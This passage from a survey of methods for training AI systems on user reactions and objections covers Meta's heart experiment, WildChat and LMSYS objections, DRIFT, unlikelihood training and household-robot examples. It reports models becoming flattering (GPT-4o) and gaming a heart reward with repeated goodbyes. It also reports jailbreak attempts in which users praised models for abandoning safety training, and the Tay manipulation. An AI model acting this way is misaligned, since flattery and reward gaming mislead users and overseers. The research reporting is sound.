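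More feedback isn't always better. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often a simulated teacher helped simulated robot arms learn to reach a target. The arms had between two and seven joints. When the teacher reported that a movement had taken the hand further from the target, the arm undid it and tried another. They compared eleven rates of help, from none to 99% of movements. No single rate was best for every arm and every stage of learning, and they concluded that the rate should change as the arm improves. Developers who rely on users' spontaneous reactions can't control that rate.

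### Objections in chatbot conversations

Chatbot users often object without pressing a feedback button, for instance by rephrasing their request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such objections in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to GPT models for daily tasks in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS users mostly came to test and compare chatbots.

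The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, said how to correct it, or asked for missing information. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. In LMSYS, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback. Praise was rare in both datasets.

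These rates exaggerate how often users object. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked out messages containing feedback. All 34 WildChat conversations had a second message, so the sample left out users who stopped after one answer. Most of the feedback also has little to do with common sense. For example, a user who asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a chart is requesting an improvement rather than reporting unacceptable behavior.

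Nobody can label millions of conversations by hand, so Liu and colleagues tried using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Newer models may do better, but the labelling program's mistakes will affect any system that learns from the logs.

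The researchers also checked whether users were objecting to refusals, since a chatbot that declines a dangerous request may annoy the person who made it. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group they sampled and were about as common before praise as before objections. Praise was less trustworthy, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average and some users praised a chatbot for giving in to an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts to talk the model out of its safety training, where users praised it to encourage it to go further.

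Earlier researchers had trained models to produce more answers like those users praised and fewer like those they objected to. Liu and colleagues found that this can make a model worse. They instead had a stronger model rewrite the answers using the users' objections, then trained on the rewritten answers. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

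### Are objections too noisy to use?

One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons seemed especially discouraging. They had the stronger model answer LMSYS questions twice, once with the user's objection and once from scratch. A reward model rated the answer written with the objection higher only 19% of the time when it was not given the objection, and 48% of the time when it was.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judging is at fault. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model insert four kinds of error, one at a time. For example, a database command to delete inactive users became one to delete all users. They then asked a large and a small model to improve each faulty answer, with and without an objection that explained how to fix it. They repeated the test with 1,000 objections from real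 conversations. The table gives the share of problems that the revised answers fixed.

| Source of the problem | Model revising the answer | Without the objection | With the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversation | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversation | Small | 26% | 53% |

Even just telling the small model that something was wrong raised its rate on a smaller set of planted errors from 49.2% to 59.5%, compared with 80.8% for the full explanation. A model with a lot of prior knowledge can evidently use feedback that carries as little information as the signals Turing worried about, though it gains much more from an explanation in words.

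Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a strong model judge which revision was better. In the real conversations where only the revision made with the objection had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A further test suggested that models are worse at judging answers to questions on which they could not find the error themselves. Improvements in style also seemed to sway the judge.

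The results with planted errors are more convincing because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with each answer. For real conversations, they counted a problem as fixed if a model classified the revision as addressing the user's objection, which gives an obvious advantage to a reviser that has read the objection. Agreement between that model and a human checker was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

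Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model in their experiments. They found that an objection to an answer helps a model repair that answer. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a model on many repaired answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to carry over to training, but nobody can be sure until someone tests it with judges that notice the repairs.

Other researchers try to clean the logs first. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a system that condenses conversations into rules and pairs of better and worse answers. It then compares the feedback with the model's existing knowledge and filters out what looks like noise. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also turns users' reactions into such pairs, and a method called DRIFT bases its training on dissatisfied users because they are easier to find than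 satisfied ones.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has tested training on user reactions with its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to an answer by holding a finger on it. They chose it partly because people who gave hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two after their first visit. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so collecting 900 hearts, the number of comparisons used to teach the backflip, takes around 900,000 answers.

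The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which ones would get a heart. They made hearted answers 10% of the examples so that there were enough to learn from. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by reward models trained on experts' ratings. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

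Meta assigned users to the three versions at random and collected at least a million requests for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight, from about 1,000 per million answers to about 1,097, and by 28% with the heavy one, to about 1,280. The smaller rise is uncertain because its margin of error includes increases close to zero.

The side effects grew with the weight. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and by 16% with the heavy one, and safety scores fell in both cases. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavy one. The version with the heavy weight sometimes said goodbye again and again to a user who had typed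 gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, though asking one is often the common-sense response to an unclear request.

Han and colleagues found that the heart model mostly captured a cheerful tone and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Hearts also give little information about limits. When 99.9% of answers get no heart, an insulting answer looks the same as a correct one. A thumbs-down would separate them better if enough people pressed it.

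### Silence and uneven reactions

Developers can get more data from things users do anyway. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used corrections by programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the company's tool suggested code, the system recorded the text before and after the suggestion and waited until the programmer moved on. It then treated whatever code stood between them as the answer the tool should have given. A second model trimmed this code to the part the programmer had needed at that moment. After the tool was trained on these corrections, programmers accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%.

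Every programmer who uses the tool supplies such data, including those who would never press a feedback button. Dong and colleagues assume that the final code is correct because the programmer is responsible for it. This assumption is reasonable for code that has to run, but programmers also leave security holes and bad habits in their code, and the tool would learn those too.

Other everyday actions are more ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses one of these, copying an answer. Copying shows that the user liked the answer, but not copying does not show dislike, because many people read a good answer and leave. Users also copy some kinds of answer more than others. They paste facts into documents, but they rarely copy a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed.

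The researchers write Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on such a preference, and Y is 1 if the developer sees a copy. Suppose users like 80% of both factual answers and chats, but copy 70% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chats they like. The developer then sees copies of 56% of the factual answers and 4% of the chats. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would learn to give chats very low scores, even though users like them as often as factual answers.

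The better approach is to estimate the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer. If p is the chance of liking and t the chance of acting, this probability is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt). For the factual answers it is 0.24 / 0.44, or about 55%. For the chats it is 0.76 / 0.96, or about 79%. Wang and colleagues propose training one model to estimate p and another to estimate t. Their method uses these estimates to split uncopied answers into liked and disliked shares, updates both models on those shares, and repeats.

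Researchers tested the new method on three collections of answers that people had already rated, hiding most of the ratings to simulate users who seldom react. A reward model trained by counting silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings, while one trained with the new method explained 31%, 52% and 79%. In the third collection, leaving out either the correction for silence or the one for uneven reactions lowered the 79% to between 65% and 68%.

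The method only partly solves the problem, because its proof of accuracy assumes that it has already estimated the shares correctly, which is the hard part. A copying rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users like the chats and 5% of those users copy them, or that 5% like the chats and 80% of those copy them. Telling these cases apart requires further assumptions about which answers resemble each other. In the simulations, at least 10% of the users who liked an answer reacted to it, a far higher rate than Meta's hearts suggest.

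Users who don't object to an output don't necessarily approve of it. They may object readily to a chart without labels but seldom to bad financial advice, because they don't yet know the advice is bad.

### Finding the errors that nobody reports

The errors that matter most are the hardest to learn about from user reactions. In an invented example, 100 out of a million conversations with an AI agent contain a serious error, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Users report 1% of these errors, or one in total. They also complain about something minor, such as tone or length, in 0.5% of the other 999,900 conversations, or about 5,000. So about one complaint in 5,000 concerns a serious error.

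Collecting more conversations doesn't change the ratio of serious-error reports to other complaints. Ten million conversations would bring ten reports of serious errors and about 50,000 other complaints. Sorting the complaints by severity helps a developer find the serious errors and give them extra weight in training. But for each serious error that users report, another 99 lead to no complaint, so those would still be missing from the data.

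Targeted sampling means reviewing conversations that are more likely to contain a serious error, whether or not anyone complained. For example, the developer could flag every conversation in which the agent deleted something, spent money or sent a message. Suppose this flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100 with serious errors. One in 125 flagged conversations then contains a serious error, so reviewers who read 5,000 of them and recognise every error would find about 40. Reading the 5,000 complaints would turn up one, and 5,000 conversations picked at random would have only about a 39% chance of including any.

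The developer could also ask the users, since reviewers may not know that a deleted file was the only copy. If the agent asked users in the flagged conversations a day later whether the deletion had been a mistake, and 30% answered, the developer would get 3,000 answers, about 24 of them from people affected by a serious error. These answers would reflect actual consequences, as Silver and Sutton want, but users who are asked often may stop answering.

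Flags only catch the kinds of error that somebody anticipated. In this example, 20 serious errors remain among 990,000 unflagged conversations, or one in 49,500, and these may reveal the very unwritten limits that the proposal is meant to uncover. Reviewers should therefore read some unflagged conversations too, even though they will usually find nothing. The developer must also correct for the sampling, because serious errors occur in 0.8% of the flagged conversations but only 0.01% of all conversations. A system trained on the flagged ones alone could become far too reluctant to act.

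### Trolls, unwelcome answers and honest disagreement

Some people give false feedback on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day users got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users who exploited a weakness. Some of the posts came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, so the case is poor evidence of how much Tay had learned, but it does show how quickly hostile users can find a system that adapts to them.

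In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Da Ju, Jing Xu and colleagues compared ways of filtering out trolls. Some methods examined each message separately, and others looked at everything a user had sent. The second kind generally worked better, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. One strange rating could be a slip, but someone who praises every insult and objects to every polite answer is probably not sincere.

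These methods need a history of each user's reactions, and that history is often short. Most of Cobot's users gave 20 reactions or fewer over five months, and a troll can start over with a new account. The methods could also silence sincere people whose views are unusual. If most users enjoy jokes about some minority, a member of that minority who objects every time will disagree with the majority as consistently as a troll does.

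Honest users can also object to a correct answer because they don't like it. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. Similarly, a teenager might scold a household robot for refusing to mix two cleaning products. OpenAI's GPT-4o became flattering in 2025 after an update that gave users' ratings more influence, which suggests that users can also reward poor answers because they like them.

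People also disagree about what is acceptable, and the group that complains most may not be the largest. Suppose a company's robots recycle advertising leaflets in 1,000 homes one week and leave them on the table the next. Of these households, 700 want the leaflets recycled and 300 want to keep them. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second complain when the robots do the opposite of what they want, the company receives 14 complaints about leaving leaflets and 60 about recycling them. Training the robots to minimize complaints would teach them to stop recycling leaflets, even though 70% of households want them to.

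Learning a separate policy for each household avoids this, as it did for Cobot, but leaves very little feedback for each one. Another option is to sort objections by whom they concern. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each objection should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model decided that only 47.9% should, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of the decisions in a sample. In their example of a personal objection, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A company that trains one model for everybody has good reason to set such objections aside. But a robot working for the family that spreads its tax forms on the floor most needs to remember the personal ones.

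### Consent

Users of Meta's chatbot can click a heart to express pleasure, but probably few of them think of it as training data. Han and colleagues report that an internal review board approved their study as posing minimal risk, and that they analysed conversations that contained no identifying details, under the platform's terms of service. WildChat made the exchange clearer by giving users free access in return for sharing their conversations.

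Consent becomes more important as developers turn to reactions that people cannot easily hold back. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk job site and used their webcams to estimate where on the screen they were looking. The workers asked a chatbot 1,336 questions in multi-turn conversations. A reward model that used these recordings predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for a model that used only the text of the answers. The gain would be attractive to a company whose users rarely press a feedback button, but the company would have to track their eye movements as well as their mouse movements.

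Asking permission is fairer, but it reduces the amount of data and changes who supplies it. People who agree to leave a webcam running probably differ from those who refuse, for example in what they consider intrusive. A home robot's cameras also pick up children and visitors, who have never accepted its maker's terms.

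## Turning an objection into a change in the model

Even if a developer knows which action the tidying robot's owner objected to, the developer still has to decide what the robot should do instead and where else the objection applies. "Not that one" doesn't settle either question, so the answers have to come from the training method and the model's earlier knowledge.

### The information in a rejection

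Suppose the robot can do ten things with a sheet of paper, all equally likely to be right, and the family accepts only one. Information theory measures an answer in bits, and one bit halves the possibilities. An objection leaves nine of the ten possibilities and gives log2(10/9), or about 0.15 bits, while an approval leaves only one and gives log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. A robot that tried the actions in random order would get 4.5 objections on average before finding the right one.

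The values swap if the family accepts nine of the actions and forbids one, such as shredding. Each approval is then worth 0.15 bits. An objection is worth 3.3 bits because it identifies the forbidden action, but it comes only after the robot has shredded something.

Before the first trial, the expected information is the same in both homes, at 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or about 0.47 bits. But a "no" gives a lot of information where objections are rare and very little where almost everything is wrong.

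A "no" provides more information when the robot already has some idea of which actions are acceptable. Suppose only one of ten actions is acceptable, and the robot assigns a 45% probability to each of two actions and divides the remaining 10% among the other eight. An objection to one of the two likelier actions then provides log2(1/0.55), or 0.86 bits, more than five times as much as if all ten were equally likely.

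### Where the lost probability goes

Those figures apply to an ideal learner that works out everything an objection implies. Ordinary training only adjusts probabilities, and lowering one raises others.

Suppose the robot recycles a loose sheet with probability 0.6, shreds it with probability 0.3 and puts it on the table with probability 0.1. Its policy gives each action a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The owner objects to recycling, so the developer takes one step of size 1 in the direction that most quickly lowers the logarithm of that action's probability. The scores change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, and the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Shredding gains 87% of the probability that recycling lost, although the owner would like it even less.

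If the owner then objects to shredding, the same kind of step changes the probabilities to 0.64 for recycling, 0.24 for shredding and 0.13 for the table. After two justified complaints, the robot is more likely to recycle the sheet than it was at the start. A single approval of the table, applied to the original probabilities, would have raised the probability of that action from 0.10 to 0.31.

Large neural networks use the same settings in many situations, so a step that makes the robot less likely to recycle a tax form may also change how it handles a newspaper or a dinner plate.

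### Training on rejected answers alone

In 2019, Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, an early remedy for language models' tendency to repeat themselves. Alongside ordinary training on human text, they penalised words that would cause repetition. If a model assigns probability p to an unwanted word, the penalty is −log(1 − p), which is large when p is near 1 and almost zero when p is near 0.

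The table compares this penalty with two alternatives. The push is the rate at which training lowers the score of the rejected answer.

| What training minimises | Push on the rejected answer | Push at p = 0.6 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 − p | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| −log(1 − p), unlikelihood training | p | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| p itself | p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.01 |

For a single choice, all three formulas shift the scores in the same proportions, so they all favour the runner-up. They differ in how hard they push as the rejected answer gets rarer. Minimising log p pushes harder and continues after the answer has practically disappeared, which can damage the rest of the model, while the other two formulas push less.

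Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, kept log p and added a restraint. Their method maximises

α × (average log-probability of accepted answers) − (1 − α) × (average log-probability of rejected answers) − β × (distance from a reference model).

The reference model is usually an earlier version of the model being trained, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. Setting α to 0 leaves only the term for rejected answers and the term that keeps the model close to the reference model.

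The tidying robot shows why β matters. Suppose its original policy is the reference and recycling is the only rejected action. Under the best new policy, each action's probability is proportional to β times its old probability, with 1 subtracted for recycling. With β = 2, the new probabilities are 0.2 for recycling, 0.6 for shredding and 0.2 for the table. With β = 4, the robot still recycles 47% of the time. Below about 1.67, the value for recycling is negative and no best policy exists, because pushing the probability of recycling closer to zero always improves the score. The restraint prevents this collapse, but it also keeps shredding three times as likely as the table, as it was before the complaint.

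Abdolmaleki and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated walking and object-handling tasks. Training on rejections alone worked well when β was above 1 but could collapse quickly without the restraint, whereas training on acceptances alone worked at every value of β they tried.

They also tested the method on recordings of a robot arm stacking objects. Imitating all 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, earned an average reward of 24. Adding a term for the good actions in the first 40,000 attempts raised this only to 26, while adding one for the bad actions raised it to 77. Using both gave 93. The researchers had chosen the data to make the effect strong, but the result shows that knowing which examples to avoid can make a poor collection useful. A small language model also learned faster from accepted and rejected answers together than from either kind alone.

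Nobody in these experiments objected to anything in person. Trained scoring models sorted the actions and answers into good and bad.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that supporters of learning from objections cite most eagerly. Its "negative reinforcement" is what psychologists call punishment. A language model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and a program checked them. One copy of the model trained only on its wrong answers, by lowering p as in the last row of the table. Other copies trained only on their right answers or on both kinds.

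Qwen3-4B, one of the two models in the study, solved 94.0% of the test problems on the first try after training on wrong answers alone. A standard method that used both right and wrong answers reached 93.9%, and training on right answers alone brought no improvement. Training the other model on right answers raised its first-try accuracy but made its answers less varied. With more than eight tries per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before this training.

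Zhu and colleagues explain the success as a refinement of knowledge the model already has. When training makes one continuation less likely, the lost probability moves to the others in proportion to how likely they already were, and a model that is good at mathematics already favours the right ones. Qwen3-4B fits this description, since even without this training it scored 94.5% when allowed to reason at length before answering.

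The negative feedback in this experiment came from a program that checked mathematics answers. Unlike the program, people can get bored, keep quiet out of politeness or object to a correct answer. The model's second choice was also often right, whereas the tidying robot's second choice is to use the shredder. The experiment shows that a capable model can improve by learning what to avoid, but not whether people's objections are accurate and complete enough to have the same effect.

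Which mistakes people object to may matter as much as how many they object to. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that during one critical phase of training, each extra wrong example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra right one. Models also learned much more from near-misses than from random errors. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. For the tidying robot, a near-miss might be recycling a flyer with a phone number scribbled on the back. An objection to that is more useful than an objection to throwing the sofa cushions out of the window, which the robot was unlikely to do.

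### Pairing a complaint with a better answer

An objection becomes more useful once the developer supplies an alternative response. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model on users' dissatisfaction, has the model write the alternative itself. The study started from 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT. A labelling program had found dissatisfaction in about 12% of them and satisfaction in about 5%.

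The method first trains the model on 491 cases in which a user complained and then liked the revised answer. It then repeats three steps.

1. Take an answer that a user disliked and label it "rejected".
2. Show the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and tell it to improve on that answer. Label the new answer "chosen".
3. Train the model to prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one.

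The third step uses direct preference optimisation, a common method that needs no separate reward model. It measures how much more likely each answer has become since training began. If r⁺ is that ratio for the chosen answer and r⁻ is the ratio for the rejected one, training minimises

−log σ(β × (log r⁺ − log r⁻)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, then with β = 1 σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would fall by exactly as much if the chosen answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The formula rewards a gap between the two answers, and a model can widen the gap while moving away from both.

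After two rounds of training on all the complaints, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 51.7 on a test of realistic requests, up from 48.7. With a rival method that used less data and took answers users had praised as its good examples, the score fell to 37.9. Older ChatGPT models had written those praised answers, so the rival method may have failed because it imitated weaker models, and the comparison doesn't establish that complaints work better than praise.

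A fairer comparison replaced the answers users had actually disliked with answers the model wrote before seeing the complaint. The model trained on this data scored 46.2, below the untrained model, which suggests that real failures are worth keeping in the data.

Results on a second test were less impressive. The share of answers that a judging model preferred rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. Most of that smaller rise had already appeared after training on the 491 revised answers. Wang and colleagues also don't have anyone check that the chosen answers are better, so if the model misinterprets a complaint, DRIFT trains it to repeat the error.

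### Using the words of a complaint

A complaint usually concerns only part of an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own understanding to find that part. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for only YES or NO.

The method runs the model over its original answer twice, once as before and once with the complaint added to the request. For each word or piece of a word, it computes

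A = log(probability after reading the complaint ÷ probability before).

Training raises the probability of pieces with a positive A and lowers the probability of those with a negative A. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.75 and lowers the probability of continuing with "water" from 0.80 to 0.10. A is then +0.07 for "YES" and −2.08 for "water", so training barely changes the probability of "YES" but greatly reduces the probability of continuing with "water". COACH would have applied one rating to the whole action, including the part the user liked.

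A user who changes the subject has almost no effect. When a user asked for an email and then asked a multiplication question, A stayed near zero throughout. This partly solves the problem of telling objections apart from other messages, which the small labelling model that Liu and colleagues tried failed to solve.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on every test they report. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and a measure of how often a judge preferred its answers rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the preference measure, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding requests fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The researchers think small models interpret complaints less reliably.

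The same method can adapt a model to one person. After the model had 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model in more than 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again. A household might need this flexibility, but a manipulative user could exploit it just as easily, and the researchers warn that the method cannot tell a sincere complaint from a hostile one.

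The method also depends on the complaint containing a reason that the model can use. If the user writes only "no", the second reading may hardly differ from the first. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a language model to infer the reason. The system sorts reactions in real shopping conversations into five types. One type is a rejection with no hint of what to change. Another covers requirements that the agent could have worked out from the customer's profile, the context or common sense, so it directly records common-sense failures.

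The system writes a short explanation of each usable complaint and adds it to what the model reads the second time. It leaves abandoned conversations and changes of subject out of training. If a user only says "no," the system can guess the reason and give the model a detailed correction, but a wrong guess makes that correction wrong.

### Are prohibitions better than preferences?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should mostly ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. The paper offers a theory and no new experiments. Cheng writes that which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they know and trade-offs among many qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. Models therefore learn shortcuts, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng claims that prohibitions, by contrast, are separate, checkable, stable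 and few enough to list, and that each new one rules out some bad behaviour without allowing any that was already excluded, until nearly everything left is acceptable.

Some of the evidence supports this case. Wrong answers alone were enough to train a mathematics model, and bad examples helped the stacking robot far more than good ones did. The bit counts also support it, as long as few actions are forbidden.

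But those experiments do not favour prohibitions over preferences in general. The stacking robot and the small language model did best with both kinds of example. Zhu and colleagues also recommended giving wrong answers more weight while keeping the right ones. Cheng cites Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges answers against written principles, as a success for prohibitions, but it is also a preference method. Its reinforcement learning stage trains on comparisons in which a model picks the better of two answers.

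The claim that prohibitions are stable and separate fits common sense badly, though it suits rules such as "do not invent citations". Whether a behaviour is acceptable depends on the setting, just as a preference does, as the ratings of reading in Strimling and colleagues' study showed. Prohibitions also need exceptions. If a family tells its robot never to bin anything with handwriting on it, the robot will keep old shopping lists, and fixing this means allowing something the rule had excluded.

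Prohibitions can also conflict. A robot that must never touch people's belongings and must never leave a knife within a child's reach cannot obey both rules when someone puts their own knife on the coffee table.

A robot can also satisfy almost every prohibition by doing nothing. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive feedback, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logic. That narrower proposal is reasonable, but most unstated limits on acceptable conduct fall somewhere between the two groups, because the robot has to respect them while still tidying the room.

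### From one objection to a rule

An owner who objects when the robot bins a drawing might mean that it should never bin paper, never bin anything made by hand, never bin this particular drawing, or never bin things without asking. All four rules predict the objection equally well, so the robot can't tell from the objection alone which one the owner means. If the owner then watches the robot bin a flyer without asking and doesn't mind, the first and last rules become unlikely. To choose between the other two, the robot has to see how the owner reacts when it bins a second drawing, ask the owner, or rely on some earlier idea of what people value.

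Language models often apply corrections too broadly. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied corrections such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." When they put a correction like this into a model's instructions, the model also changed its behaviour where the correction did not apply. With existing methods, the better a model followed a correction, the more it over-applied it.

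Their remedy starts by having GPT-4 write practice requests. For a user who wants only code in reply to specific Python questions, a request to write a queue in Python is in scope. Asking whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is a near-miss, because it mentions Python but needs an answer in words. The researchers add unrelated requests, such as one about the Haitian revolution, from an existing collection. Training then minimises

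preference loss on in-scope requests + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × imitation loss on near-misses.

The preference loss trains the model to prefer an answer revised to fit the correction over its original answer. The imitation losses train it to keep answering other requests as before, and the two λ weights set the strength of these losses. The method cut over-application by 30%, while the models followed the corrections about as well as they did when the corrections were in their instructions.

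For the tidying robot, a developer could generate scenes with other children's drawings, near-misses such as a printed colouring page from a cereal box, and unrelated chores such as loading the dishwasher. But GPT-4 would sort the scenes into these groups. The emoji correction includes its own limits, while "not that one" does not, so GPT-4 would set the scope by what it predicts an average family would want. If this family collects cereal boxes, the training would teach the robot to keep throwing them out.

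In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) work with messages that people write naturally, which often mix several demands. Their system splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original request. If every fully correct answer must satisfy a part, the system treats that part as a fix and trains the model's default behaviour on it. If only some correct answers satisfy it, the system treats it as an optional refinement, and a second component learns to apply it when it suits a later request. The system learns nothing from unrelated or unclear parts.

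In their example, a factual correction and a length limit are fixes, a request for a kitchen analogy is a refinement, and a request for an unrelated poem teaches nothing. Common-sense limits are harder to sort. The model has to decide whether "tidy the living room" already implies that the tax form must be kept, even though it is the same model whose conduct needs correcting. This can still work, since the household tests by Farag and colleagues found that models recognise unsafe actions much more reliably than they avoid them in a plan. It works less well for a limit specific to one family, which no model could infer from the request.

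A robot at Yale University turned an objection into a rule using very little data. According to Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people’s stuff*, Xuan Tan played with only the red blocks on a table, and the robot inferred that they all belonged to one person. Tan then told it to throw everything away. When it reached for a red block, Tan stopped it and said, "That's mine." The robot then threw away everything except the red blocks. When Tan's colleague Jake Brawer later told it to throw away a red block, it refused, explaining that it could not discard things Tan owned.

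One objection was enough to protect every red block because the researchers had already given the robot the concept of ownership. The robot only had to learn who owned what and which actions owners forbid. Without that concept, it might have concluded that red things are precious. That rule would have worked equally well on this table but failed with a red candy wrapper. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, who was not involved in the research, told Science News that it was an open question whether the approach would scale to more realistic settings.

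Each objection is also more useful if agents other than its target learn from it, as a child does when an older sibling is scolded. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built game-playing agents that can see every sanction in their group. Each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group will approve or disapprove of a behaviour, and has a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. Shared norms emerged in their simulations and, under some conditions, helped the agents cooperate.

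An agent of this kind can learn from others' mistakes as well as its own. A household robot, for example, could learn from hearing a parent tell a visitor not to move the papers on the floor. However, the sanctions in the simulations came from other programs rather than people. An agent that copies its group's punishments will also copy a pointless or cruel norm as readily as a useful one.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an AI system that people confine and train by telling it which behaviour is good or bad. They doubted that a machine would draw the right general rule from this feedback. They argued that people manage to generalise from such lessons partly because they have a common genetic design. For example, an inborn tendency to return favours helps children learn to share. A machine without that tendency might form a different concept of sharing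 that still fits every lesson it received.

Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher who quotes their argument in a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a learner may not need human genes to arrive at human concepts. Feedback reflects how people divide up the world, and a system that predicts it well may recover those divisions. He points to language programs that learned from sentences alone to represent "king" and "queen" as differing in the same way as "man" and "woman". He admits that these programs learned from human language, so they are weak evidence about a machine that learns on its own.

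Today's language models have learned from far more human text than those programs, which weakens the original argument but doesn't refute it. GPT-4.5 was accurate overall in Strimling and colleagues' study, but it rated reading in church as far less appropriate than people do. A model that generalised an objection from a misjudgement like that could confidently learn a rule that few people hold. The argument about sharing also concerns motives, and a model can predict that people will want the toys shared without having any tendency to share them.

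### When continued learning makes a model worse

Most of these studies train a model once or for a few rounds. A household robot would learn for years, and each update would affect the behaviour that people react to next. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this in 127 runs of up to a year. Small language models worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. An objection could keep an attempt out of training, and in the shopping tests it usually led to a second try.

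In an online shop with simulated customers, the untrained model scored about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work and could also read the customer's reaction, the score reached 52 after about six days, fell back to near its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

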